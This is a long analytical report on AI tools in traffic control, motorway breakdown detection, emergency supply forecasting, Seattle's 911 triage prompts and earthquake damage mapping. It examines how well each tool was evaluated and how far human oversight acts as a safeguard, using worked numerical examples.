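The public figures for Green Light are old and come mostly from Google. TechSpot's *Google's "Green Light" AI project is improving traffic lights, cutting wait times* reports that it covered 70 junctions in 12 cities early on. Google cited a "potential" for up to 30% fewer stops at the time, but Popular Science noted that the company had published no official numbers. Google had also chosen test junctions without complications such as bus lanes, trams or many pedestrians, so the figure is weak evidence for how the system would perform in a busy city centre.

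### Stopped vehicles on England's motorways

Some English motorways have no hard shoulder, so a car that breaks down may stop in the path of fast traffic. Radar monitors the road for stopped vehicles and alerts the control room. The alert also automatically displays a message about a reported obstruction on the signs ahead. This is a sensible division of work if most alerts are correct, because a warning message causes little disruption, is easy to remove, and gives the operator time to decide whether to close the lane.

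National Highways, which runs the motorways, required its stopped vehicle detection system to detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, take less than 20 seconds on average, and keep false alerts to at most 15% of all alerts. The regulator's chief executive, John Larkinson, restated these requirements in a letter to the company (Larkinson (2023), in *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*).

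In December 2022 the regulator reported that it was failing on all three. Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'* gives the figures:

| | Requirement | Measured in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 67.5% nationally |
| Average time to detect | Under 20 seconds | 43 to 65 seconds in four of the five regions |
| False alerts, as a share of all alerts | 15% or less | 63.8% to 83.5%, depending on the region |

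By then, the radar was already on every motorway of this kind, according to the BBC's *Smart motorways*. The company had set clear thresholds but hadn't made the roll-out depend on meeting them. Waiting would have had a drawback too, since the regulator found that even the faulty system had helped to shorten breakdowns in live lanes.

The share of false alerts is the positive predictive value turned round, so in the worst region about 16.5% of alerts were true. That is close to the 17.8% of the cardiac arrest model in Copenhagen. To turn the share into a workload, let *T* be the number of true alerts in a shift and *f* the share of alerts that are false:

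false alerts = *T* × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*)

As an invented example, suppose that 30 vehicles stop in a control room's area during a twelve-hour shift. If the radar detects 67.5% of them, the operator gets about 20 true alerts. If 83.5% of all alerts are false, the operator also gets about 102 false ones, or one every seven minutes. At the best region's rate, the operator would still get 36 false alerts. A system that only just met the requirements would produce 24 true alerts and about four false ones.

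Each false alert also shows drivers a warning about an obstruction that isn't there. TransportXtra reported that the regulator worried that operators and drivers would lose confidence in the system and that staff could miss real alerts.

National Highways changed the software and tested it on three stretches of motorway. The Office of Rail and Road, the regulator, reported that the updated software detected 91% to 97% of stopped vehicles there, in 5.8 to 9.7 seconds on average, and that 1% to 10% of alerts were false. In the invented shift, even the weakest of those results would mean about 27 true alerts and three false ones. The company then extended the fix to all 21 stretches.

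However, it had changed the test as well as the software. Highways Magazine's *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable* reports that 80% of the stops in the new test were in emergency areas and only 20% in live lanes, where a stopped car is in most danger. When the regulator asked how much of the improvement came from the new method, the company analysed data from before and after the fix with both the old and new methods. Both showed improvement on all three measures. This is good evidence that the software improved, but weaker evidence of exactly how well it detects stopped cars in live lanes.

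The national average also hid some poor results. Highways Magazine found that when the company retested individual stretches in 2023, one in four detected less than 80% of stopped vehicles, and the worst detected 66%. The speed requirement is also an average, so a few very quick detections can make up for some slow ones. Fewer than half of the stretches detected at least 80% of stopped vehicles within 20 seconds, and the worst detected 47% in that time.

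The regulator's figures for 2024 still showed the system meeting its requirements nationally, but a third of the stretches tested fell below the minimum detection rate (Ames, 2025, *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests*). The company tested only 12 stretches, down from 21, because it had switched off the technology in many places while builders added emergency areas.

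## Forecasts and planners in emergency supply chains

A planner who orders medical kits for the rainy season has weeks to question a forecast, far longer than an operator has for a stopped-vehicle alert. But she makes one large decision instead of many small ones.

Public bodies forecast demand for relief items, vaccines and medicines, and predict which suppliers are likely to fail. A planner who is warned about a supplier may sign a second contract or hold more stock.

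Demand forecasts are usually based on records of what clinics and warehouses handed out, which can differ from what people needed. If a clinic used all 100 doses it received, its records may look the same whether 100 patients came or 300. A model trained on such records will underestimate demand in the places that ran out, unless someone who knows those places corrects it.

### How many kits to order

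In an invented example, a health ministry orders cholera treatment kits for an eight-week rainy season. The forecast gives a probability for each level of demand:

| Kits needed | Chance | Chance of needing this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 30% | 70% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 100% |

The average is 2,900 kits. Each unused kit expires, which wastes $20. Each missing kit costs $80, which covers an emergency flight and a rough allowance for the harm from the delay.

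One more kit is worth ordering if the chance that a patient will need it, times $80, exceeds the chance that nobody will, times $20. That is true whenever the chance of needing it is above 20%. The chance is 30% for the 4,000th kit but only 10% for the 4,001st, so the ministry should order 4,000. Operations researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a newspaper seller who has to choose his stock each morning. The general rule is to order the smallest quantity for which

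chance that demand is no higher than the order ≥ shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + waste cost)

Here the right-hand side is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%.

| Order | Expected cost of waste | Expected cost of shortage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | $9,200 | $36,800 | $46,000 |
| 3,000 | $10,000 | $32,000 | $42,000 |
| 4,000 | $24,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 |
| 5,000 | $42,000 | $0 | $42,000 |

Ordering the average would cost $14,000 more than ordering 4,000. A planner can't work this out from the average alone, so she needs the whole range of outcomes with their probabilities. Many interviewees in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of the harm that forecasts can do, said that managers often don't grasp the difference between the average and the range.

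The $80 cost of a missing kit matters as much as the forecast. If it were more than $180, the best order would be 5,000 kits. A model can't learn from demand records how bad a shortage is, so someone responsible for both the budget and the patients should set that cost.

### A closed port and a closed road

Suppose the planner hears that the port is about to close and the next shipment will arrive four weeks late. Her order now has to last 12 weeks instead of eight. If patients keep needing kits at the same weekly rate, every level of demand in the forecast rises by half, and the best order becomes 6,000. Staying with 4,000 would cost about $83,000 on average, compared with $48,000 for 6,000. If she thinks the port is as likely to stay open as to close, the same rule gives an order of 4,500.

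A closed road calls for a different change. Suppose a quarter of the patients live in a valley and floods will soon cut the only road to it. Those patients will still need kits, so the ministry shouldn't order fewer, but it should send about a quarter of the stock there before the road closes. The planner should probably order a few extra, because nobody will be able to move spare kits in or out. She should also record the closure, or the model may later treat the drop in deliveries as a drop in demand.

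She should not raise the forecast just to be safe, because the ordering rule already adds a safety margin. If she raises the average from 2,900 to 4,000, and every level of demand in proportion, the rule gives an order of about 5,500 kits. That is more than the worst case in the original forecast, and the expected cost rises to about $52,000. If she thinks shortages are worse than the ministry assumes, she should argue for a higher shortage cost, which her colleagues can see and dispute.

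### When planners changed the forecasts

Companies have much more data than relief agencies on what happens when people change a forecast. According to a survey cited in *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, 55.6% of company forecasts combined statistics with human judgement.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual demand. In three of the companies, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve it more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it.

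*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) is an earlier draft of the study with more detail, though its figures may differ from the final ones. It covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products at four companies. Planners at the three companies that made medicines, food and household goods changed between 61% and 92% of the monthly forecasts. Planners at the fourth, a retailer, changed 14% of the weekly forecasts for one group of products and 8% for another. The error in the table is the gap between forecast and demand as a percentage of demand.

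| Change | Average error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

Both the retailer's and the manufacturers' planners made forecasts more accurate when they lowered them. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they doubled the error, and half the time demand was below the software's original figure. The manufacturers' increases slightly reduced the median error but raised the average error, presumably because some were huge overestimates.

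The retailer's smaller upward changes were in the right direction only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its larger downward changes were right 82% of the time. Fildes and colleagues assume that planners make large changes only when they trust their information, and otherwise hedge with small ones. If so, a planner with only a vague feeling about a forecast would do better not to change it.

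The average errors exaggerate the harm from upward changes, because a forecast can be 300% too high but never more than 100% too low. The ministry would also mind a spare cholera kit much less than a missing one. But neither point justifies changes in the wrong direction, and the ordering rule already accounts for a shortage being worse than a surplus.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to disasters. The study excluded products with very low sales or gaps in their history, but an emergency stockpile may sit untouched for years and then run out in a week. The reasons for over-forecasting may also differ, because a sales team hopes that a promotion will work, while a relief planner is more likely to fear running out.

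Other research mostly supports this. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises earlier studies of a British healthcare company, whose managers were good at picking out inaccurate forecasts and improved accuracy overall, but were too optimistic. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes a 2013 study of sales promotions, in which planners' changes were particularly useful when the software didn't account for the promotion. A port closure is similar, since the planner knows about an event that isn't in the model. Marmier and Cheikhrouhou (2010) gave forecasters a structured method for turning such knowledge into numbers, and in two case studies this worked better than either unaided changes or the software alone.

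Many of the forecasting specialists interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* thought that managers' changes to forecasts usually do more harm than good, partly because managers react to random variation.

Developers are now trying to automate the changes as well. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a large language model that revises the software's forecast, using a limited set of actions and giving evidence for each. This could leave a better record than planners often do, but the model could account for a closed road only if someone had reported it in a source the model could access.

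### Sierra Leone's medicines

Sierra Leone's government provides free medicines to pregnant women and children under five, but some clinics have had too much stock while others have run out. The researchers Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung worked with the government on a tool that predicts each clinic's needs and then works out how to divide the national stock. According to Penn Today's *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI*, the tool now covers more than 70 products nationwide and costs $30 a month to host.

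The clinics with the greatest need often have the worst records. The model therefore uses patterns, such as seasonal demand, from places with better data. It also has a baseline estimate of demand for each clinic, based on how many women and children live within reach, so a clinic that was often out of stock doesn't look as if it had no patients. The researchers estimated these populations from census data, satellite images and travel times.

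*Behind the Paper*, an account by one of the researchers, explains that the team trained the model to improve the allocation rather than simply to minimize forecast errors. An error of 50 doses matters far more at a clinic that is about to run out than at one with a full cupboard.

Officials can override any recommendation. Some had worried that the tool would take their jobs or that they would be blamed if something went wrong. Chung spent weeks training them and designed the screens to resemble the spreadsheets they already used.

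In a pilot in five districts, consumption of the allocated products rose by 19%, and by 32% at facilities that served poorer, more remote people. This is better evidence than a test of forecast accuracy because it measures what happened after officials used the tool. However, the tool's developers did the measuring, and consumption is only an indirect measure of access to care. Penn Today also doesn't report how often officials overrode the tool or how those overrides turned out. Without that information, it is impossible to tell whether the overrides increased or reduced the 19% gain, which came from the officials and the software together.

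### American systems

The published record on three American systems is much thinner.

The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US military, uses models to flag suppliers that may sell counterfeit, substandard or overpriced goods. One tool analyses suppliers' behaviour, past performance and patterns of fraud. Staff see a risk assessment when they award contracts. An agency official quoted by ExecutiveGov said that the software screened about a million bids a day and had helped to identify at least 350 high-risk suppliers and supplier codes. Staff cannot read a million bids a day, so in practice the software determines which suppliers get a closer look. The figure of 350 would be more informative alongside the number of flagged suppliers that turned out to be reliable and the number of bad suppliers that the software passed.

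The Defense Logistics Agency also has a central process for checking its AI projects against best practices for responsible use and the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI. But the agency's published descriptions give no error rates for the supplier models and cite no independent evaluation.

SCALE, a tool from the US Department of Commerce, uses more than 40 indicators to assess supply risks across the whole American goods economy. The department's *Fact Sheet* presents it as a diagnostic tool to combine with staff's knowledge of each industry, but doesn't say whether staff can change a score. The department asked for public comments while it was still building SCALE, according to Mondaq's *Commerce solicits public comment on supply chain resilience tools*. Comments can improve the choice of indicators but can't show whether a high score predicts a shortage. To test that, the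 department could check whether products with high scores in one year had more disruptions than other products over the next two. Its announcements cite no such test and no outside evaluation.

Tiberius, Palantir's platform for COVID-19 vaccines, was meant to track doses from the factory to vaccination sites. American Oversight's *The federal government's pandemic information sharing systems* cites a February 2021 Politico report that submitting data was confusing, which led to long delays and some contradictory information. A planner can't usefully correct an allocation if she doesn't know which figures are out of date.

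Official reviews covered the vaccine programme more broadly, so they are not evaluations of the software. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2023) recommended better reporting of where doses went and how many people received them. Some local programmes told the inspectors that they had split up large minimum orders to make vaccines easier to get, a sensible human correction unrelated to predicting demand.

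### Does more time make the review better?

The companies in the Fildes study gave staff time to consider their forecasts. People from forecasting, sales, marketing and production generally met to agree the final figures, with promotional plans, weather forecasts and stock reports available. About a third of their changes still went in the wrong direction. When the manufacturers' planners made another change in the month after a wrong one, they were wrong again 33.0% of the time, compared with 31.6% overall, so they don't seem to have learned much from the earlier mistake.

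A meeting also gives people time to lobby. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier study of a multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts.

Time helped in Sierra Leone because the researchers used some of it to visit clinics. They had wondered whether to favour rural clinics or to protect larger facilities from running out of supplies. The visits showed that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, so patients who urgently needed care travelled to the larger ones. The researchers probably wouldn't have learned this by studying the forecasts for another week.

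A review is also easy to skip when no caller is on the line. The retailer's planners left about nine in ten forecasts unchanged, although repeating the previous week's sales would have been slightly more accurate (an average error of 17.5% instead of 19.3%). An unchanged forecast could mean that a planner checked and approved it or never looked at it.

For its largest orders, an agency could ask the planner to record what she checked, such as whether the port is open, even if she doesn't change the forecast. When she does change it, the agency should keep the original and later compare both versions with what happened, as *Good intentions, unintended consequences* recommends. After a shortage, it should compare them with the number of patients who needed a kit rather than the number of kits used, which can't exceed the number in stock.

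## What pre-deployment review cannot show

The call records that dispatch models learn from leave out people who never got help, much as a tally of used kits leaves out patients who never got one. Testing before launch depends on those same records. It also largely stops once the model goes live, while callers, software and staff habits keep changing, so even a careful review will miss some problems. Seattle's fire department used AI on live 911 calls without any public review.

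### Seattle's nurse line

Software from Corti, a Danish company, has listened to medical 911 calls in Seattle since December 2023. When it detects a caller who may not need an ambulance right away, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests a transfer to a nurse line in Texas. Nobody tells the callers that software is listening. The arrangement became widely known in June 2026 through *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, an investigation by Beekman (2026) for The Seattle Times.

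The department signed an agreement in 2019 giving Corti access to 911 calls to develop its software. According to Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, staff at first used the AI only to check completed calls. Corti's *Seattle Fire Dept Triaging Accuracy* reports that the department takes 149,000 emergency medical calls a year and could reliably review only 0.25% of them, or about 370.

Also in 2019, a city technology officer warned in a memo that AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended conducting equity reviews and telling the public. The city apparently did not complete the equity steps before the live prompts began, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a news summary produced partly with AI tools.

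The city's ambulance contractor runs the nurse line, which is for minor problems, and callers may get a video consultation or a clinic visit instead of an ambulance. Some callers do need an ambulance, but the usual limits on response times don't apply to them. They can wait for hours, and the city doesn't track how long. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, a retiree, called 911, ended up on the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She never received care and later died in her apartment, and her estate is suing. This happened before Corti's prompts began, but the usual limits still don't apply to nurse line callers.

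Officials reply that dispatchers make the final decision. Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, and Fire Chief Harold Scoggins also told the city council that the final decision is theirs, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). No transfer takes place unless a dispatcher acts, so the prompts do count as assistance, but that doesn't show whether dispatchers decide better with them.

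In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the software with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line. The department has since corrected the figure to 32%. If the prompts caused the whole increase and call volume stayed the same, about one in four callers transferred to the nurse line (32 of every 132) would previously have stayed in the ordinary 911 system.

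It is unclear whether those callers were better or worse off, because Lombard said the department had no outcome figures to share. Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but he reported in 2025 that this hadn't happened. He still told the same symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work", and proposed using it on more serious calls. On the public evidence, the department had shown only that transfers rose after the prompts began, which is weak support for his claim.

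Seattle already had an ordinance that might have caught this. It requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city auditor's office reviewed the fire department's computer-aided dispatch, which recommends the type of vehicle to send, as a surveillance technology (Garcia and Jones, *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, 2022). Corti's software, which listens to callers, has had no review under the ordinance. The city must also assess each year whether the ordinance is meeting its goals (Seattle Information Technology, *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report*, 2025), but such an assessment can easily overlook a tool that nobody submitted for review.

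A new AI policy followed in September 2025, nearly two years after the prompts began. It requires people to check all AI outputs for accuracy and bias, according to KNKX's *Seattle Mayor Harrell announces new AI plan for city services* (2025). The Urbanist reports that staff must also complete a racial equity assessment before using AI in a new way. That wording could easily leave out software already in use. In June 2026 the new mayor's office said it would develop a way to reassess AI the city had previously authorised.

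In November 2026, UW Medicine was still evaluating the system and had given no results or timetable, NewsBreak reports. The mayor's office had promised an update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI. University researchers and civil rights experts wanted the city to suspend the live prompts until it had completed a full public evaluation. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that officials were also considering whether to track ambulance waits.

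Suspending the prompts would return Seattle to the arrangement under which Hogan waited ten hours, so it wouldn't make the nurse line itself safer. The department could instead hide the prompts on a random half of calls and track what happens to every caller it diverts, which would give the evaluators a fair comparison. If the department won't track those callers, the case for suspending the prompts is much stronger, because leaving them on will produce very little further evidence.

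### Patients who are missing from the records

A service learns how ill a patient was mainly from the crew who examined him, so it knows least about the people it didn't send a crew to. In an invented example, software sorts 1,000 callers and dispatchers follow every suggestion:

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent an ambulance | 48 | 552 | 600 |
| Sent to the nurse line | 12 | 388 | 400 |

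The software missed 12 of 60 urgent patients, so its sensitivity is 80%. The crews' reports don't show these misses because they cover only the top row, the patients who got an ambulance. Based on the 48 urgent patients in those reports, the software seems to have missed nobody. Collecting more reports won't help, because they will also cover only patients who got an ambulance. A test on past records has the same flaw, since dispatchers were already choosing who got an ambulance before the software arrived.

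The service can find some of the missing patients by phoning a sample of diverted callers the next day. But if staff phone 40 of the 400, there is about a 28% chance of reaching none of the 12. The sickest people may also be the least likely to pick up. Matching every diverted caller to hospital and death records avoids both problems, but it is slower and misses anyone who stayed at home in pain.

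Neither method shows whether an ambulance would have helped. To learn that, the service would have to send ambulances to a few callers chosen at random from those the software would have diverted. That is hard to ask of Scoggins, who told the council that his department has "only so many units".

### Predictions that change the data

Once staff act on a model's advice, the records of their decisions partly reflect the model. Suppose that dispatchers, left to themselves, would send 60% of callers with back pain to a nurse line. New software suggests the nurse line for all of these callers, and dispatchers go along with half of the suggestions that they would otherwise have rejected. The share of these callers who go to the nurse line becomes

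recorded share = *h* + *a*(1 − *h*) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

where *h* is the share that dispatchers would have sent anyway and *a* is the share of the remaining suggestions that they accept. A model retrained on these decisions would learn that 80% of callers with back pain belong on the nurse line. It would make the same suggestion with more confidence, though nobody has learned anything new about back pain.

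Corti has trained its software for Seattle on the city's own calls. The UW Medicine evaluators should ask whether the training data includes dispatchers' choices after a prompt, since neither the company nor the department appears to have published this.

Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence that it was right. If a model warns of crashes at a junction, the police may park a patrol car there and drivers may slow down. The junction will then look safe in the next year's records, and a model retrained on those records may stop warning about it.

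The best remedy is to hide the model's output on a small random share of calls and use those for testing and retraining. In Seattle, 5% of emergency medical calls would be about 7,500 a year. The model would still have some influence on these calls, because dispatchers who see its prompts on the other 95% may start to make the same judgments without them. Managers would also have to defend the policy if a patient came to harm on a call where good advice from the model had been hidden.

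### Callers and records that change

*Distribution shift* is a change in callers, places or record-keeping that makes live data differ from the data a model learned from. Reviewers cannot test a model on the callers a centre will have next year. A model approved in Colorado before the iPhone 14 came out, for example, would have had no training on the automatic crash alerts that skiers' phones now send. The likely cause of a reported symptom can also change. During a flu epidemic, many more of the callers who report trouble breathing will have flu, and a model trained the previous summer may misjudge them.

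Records can be wrong or go out of date without anyone noticing. *Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem* (Beekman, 2022) reports a former manager's claim that the city flagged certain addresses as dangerous to responders, based on possibly wrong information about the residents. The practice allegedly led to a man's death from a heart attack. The case didn't involve AI, but a model that used such flags would repeat their errors. It could still pass a test on past records, because those records would contain the same errors.

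The main remedy is monitoring. A centre can find out within hours if the model suddenly starts flagging more calls than usual, but some changes don't affect the number of flagged calls. The share of real emergencies that the model catches is more informative, but it takes much longer to measure.

Suppose a centre has 25 cardiac arrests a quarter, and the share the model detects drops from 85% to 70%. The expected number of misses per quarter rises from about four to seven or eight. If managers investigate whenever a quarter has eight or more misses, they will have a false alarm about once in ten years, but only a 49% chance of noticing the drop in the first quarter. A smaller centre would probably take longer to notice the drop.

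### Accents, languages and disabilities

Seattle's technology officer knew of research showing that AI could worsen racial and gender bias, according to Tribune Content Agency's *Internal Report Raised Concerns About AI Use on Seattle (WA) 911 Calls*. An overall accuracy figure can easily hide the kind of bias she warned about.

Suppose a cardiac arrest model detects 90% of arrests when the caller speaks fluent English but only 60% when the caller doesn't. A test uses 100 recorded arrests, five of them reported by callers without fluent English. The model's expected overall sensitivity is 88.5%, only 1.5 points below the 90% that everyone should get.

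Looking at the five arrests separately doesn't help much. The model would most likely catch three, but a model that was just as good for these callers as for everyone else would catch three or fewer about 8% of the time. To measure sensitivity for this group to within 10 percentage points, the centre would need about 90 such arrests, or 18 times as many recordings in all. Seattle's manual reviews would have supplied far fewer. Staff could review roughly 370 calls each year. If 5% of callers lacked fluent English, about 19 of those calls would come from this group, and very few of the 19 would concern a cardiac arrest.

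A centre can collect extra recordings from callers whom its data underrepresents and report results for each group, but someone has to work out which group each caller belongs to. Emergency records may not include race or disability, and two listeners may disagree about an accent. Some people belong to several small groups at once, such as an elderly Somali speaker whose speech is slurred from an old stroke, and no audit will have many recordings of such callers. Software that works only on speech also can't help a deaf person who contacts the centre by text.

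According to NewsBreak, city officials say Seattle's dispatchers are trained to be fair. A dispatcher who understands the caller can correct a bad prompt. But an accent that the software transcribes badly may be hard for her to follow too, especially on a poor line, and she may then rely on the prompt more than usual. If the software has missed the words "chest pain", the prompt could suggest the nurse line for someone who needs an ambulance. An audit should therefore check which service callers from each group received, as well as what the software suggested.

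### Disasters too rare to test on

A dispatch centre can test a model on another year of cardiac arrests, but a city may go decades without a major earthquake. One Concern, a start-up, offered cities software that predicted which areas an earthquake would damage most, so that responders could go there first.

*This High-Tech Solution to Disaster Response*, The Living Library's extract from a New York Times article, describes how T.J. McDonald, who worked for Seattle's office of emergency management, examined a simulated earthquake on the company's map. A popular big-box store was greyed out, meaning the software had not analysed conditions there. Mind Matters (2020), in a critical commentary, adds that the store was a Costco and that the software had missed it because it relied mainly on residential data. When the company added the store, the University of Washington disappeared from the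 map. The damage predictions also changed dramatically with each version.

A map based on where people live would be most useful for an earthquake at night. On a weekday afternoon, thousands of people could be in shops or lecture halls that the software had left out.

San Francisco was ending its contract by August 2019. Risk & Insurance's *Carriers Will Pay When Insurtech Doesn’t Deliver on Big Promises* reports that a few cities didn't renew after finding errors in the predictions that they considered serious enough to cause deaths. These are second-hand accounts of the cities' views, but anyone looking at the map could have confirmed that the store and the university were missing.

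Even a perfect record would prove little. Suppose that the software's predictions were good enough in five earthquakes in a row. By the same reasoning as for error-free calls,

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.45

so the predictions could still be bad 45% of the time. Dan Ghiorso, a fire chief whose station is a couple of hundred feet from the San Andreas fault, hoped that the software would replace his educated guesses about where to look for damage. When KQED published his comments, he had yet to put it to the test.

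The best available check is probably to have people who know the city examine the map, as McDonald did. This can catch a conspicuous error such as a missing Costco, but nobody can see at a glance that the software has underestimated the damage to an ordinary street. An expert quoted by KQED also described the company's methods as opaque, so an outsider couldn't easily check those instead.

Emergency managers can also run an exercise in which the map is wrong and see whether staff still send someone to check the blank areas. This tests how staff use the map, but it can't show whether the predictions are accurate, because whoever writes the exercise decides where the damage is.

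### Updates after approval

Approval of One Concern's first map would have been a poor guide to the later version, which left out the university. Dispatch software also changes, and the model in the Swedish trial changed twice.

The usual remedy is to test the new version on the same calls as the old one before it goes live, but the totals alone can mislead. Suppose both versions catch 85 of the same 100 cardiac arrests, but the new one misses ten that the old one caught and catches ten that the old one missed. If the ten new misses all came from callers with the same accent, the update has made detection worse for those callers without changing the total. Reviewers should therefore listen to the calls on which the two versions disagree. Here there are only 20, which would take an afternoon.

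A fixed set of test calls becomes less representative as callers change, and a supplier that knows the set can tune its software to pass. The centre can replace some of the calls every few months without showing the new ones to the supplier. The contract also needs to require notice of every update, including updates to the speech recogniser, because these can change the model's input even when the model stays the same.

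A new use of an AI model needs approval as much as a new version does. Seattle's fire department first used AI to check completed calls, then to prompt dispatchers during live ones, and Sayre has proposed extending the prompts to more serious calls. The possible errors become more dangerous with each step. A mistake in checking a completed call may give a dispatcher an unfair mark, while a mistake during a live call may send a patient to the wrong place.

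### Storms and overloaded servers

Many systems work well until they are nearly full. The queueing formula for a station with one ambulance also works for a computer that handles tasks one at a time. If each task takes two seconds on average and the computer is busy half the time, the average wait before a task starts is also two seconds. At 90% it is 18 seconds, and at 99%, with not quite twice as many tasks as at 50%, it is over three minutes. Advice that arrives three minutes late is useless to someone handling a cardiac arrest.

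Reviewers can find out how many calls a system can handle by replaying recorded calls at several times the normal rate. Such a test might have warned the Copenhagen researchers that their servers were too small. But in a real storm, power and phone lines may fail at the same time, and callers report things that rarely appear in the recordings, such as a live cable across a driveway.

Snohomish County, near Seattle, launched its non-emergency AI agent, Ava, in late 2024 on the day of a historic "bomb cyclone", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. A launch like that tests the agent under heavy load immediately, but the centre has no earlier record of ordinary days to compare the results with.

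Staff also need to practise working without the software. London's ambulance service learned this in 1992, when it went live with no paper backup. A drill on a quiet morning can show whether staff remember the procedure, but not whether three people could manage with 60 callers waiting. A drill at the busiest hour would put real callers at risk. Simulated calls in a training room are a reasonable compromise if trainers send far more than staff can comfortably handle.

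### Errors that staff and callers report

Some errors become apparent only after a system is in use. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI agent nicknamed Lezle answers non-emergency calls. Early on, it told some callers who had been in car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. A reviewer from another county might have missed this error, because the right advice depends on local rules. Taylor says in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that dispatchers take such errors to senior managers, who fix them or refer them to the programmer.

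Dispatchers' reports are most useful for calls that reach a dispatcher. Lezle took close to 5,000 calls in nearly two months and handled more than half of them alone. If a caller accepts bad advice and hangs up, the log may record the call as resolved by the agent. The words "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" trigger an immediate transfer to a person, but a caller who says her husband is "sort of snoring" uses none of them. Someone should also listen to a random sample of the calls the agent finished by itself.

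Incident reports can also attribute harm to software that didn't cause it. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links Corti's software to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. If this refers to Hogan's case, the link is wrong, because she called the year before the prompts began. An incident report should at least give the date of the call, the version of the software, what the software suggested and what the dispatcher did.

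## When human oversight works as a safeguard, and what the law requires

When critics ask whether a dispatch model is safe, officials often reply that a person makes the final decision, as Seattle's fire chief did. The person makes the system safe only if four things are true:

1. The dispatcher knows things that the model doesn't.
2. She can recognise when the model is wrong.
3. She has the time and authority to do something about it.
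4. She will actually do it.

If any one of them fails, the model's mistake goes through. Suppose that each holds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones do. The dispatcher then corrects 0.8⁴ of the model's errors, or 41%. She will also reject some good recommendations. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and she rejects a share *w* of its correct recommendations, then

errors with oversight = 10% × (1 − 0.41) + 90% × *w*

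When *w* is 5%, the result is 10.4%. Although she catches two errors in five, there are slightly more errors than if the model had worked alone. (All these figures are invented.) Her oversight may still be worth having if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she adds.

### Testing the four premises

Dispatchers often have information that a model lacks, for example that a patient is lying outdoors in the cold. But automation can also leave an operator with less information than the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) retells the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The automatic system received data on the water in the steam generator, but the operators had no direct gauge for it and had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that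 there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started, and over a third of the core melted.

Operators recognise errors more easily when they can check a recommendation against other information. Call workers in Allegheny County could look up the records behind a risk score, and they followed the score less often when it was wrong. But when a model fails to flag a cardiac arrest, the operator has nothing on the screen to check. The Swedish dispatchers could see every mark and talk to the nurses, yet their overrides still seem to have done worse than the model.

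Human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, says Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*. They can have the least time when the automation stops working. Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot had switched itself off, and the pilots had a few minutes to work out what was wrong. A dispatcher who takes over only when the model fails may face a similar problem on a smaller scale, with a full queue and little recent practice.

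Operators can also have formal authority that they can't use effectively. In 1992, London's ambulance call-takers could refuse the ambulance the system proposed, but the system worked worse whenever people overruled it.

Whether a dispatcher uses her authority to override the model probably depends on the consequences for her. She alone is to blame if she overrides it and is wrong, but if she follows it and is wrong, she can at least say that she did what it recommended. CISA describes quality-assurance software that reviews calls in real time and helps managers assess staff performance. If such software marks dispatchers down for departing from a prompt, they will do so less often, even when they have good reason to. Monitoring can also help the staff who oversee the model. In North Central Texas, supervisors are testing software that flags a call-taker who has handled several tragic calls,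 so that they can give her a break.

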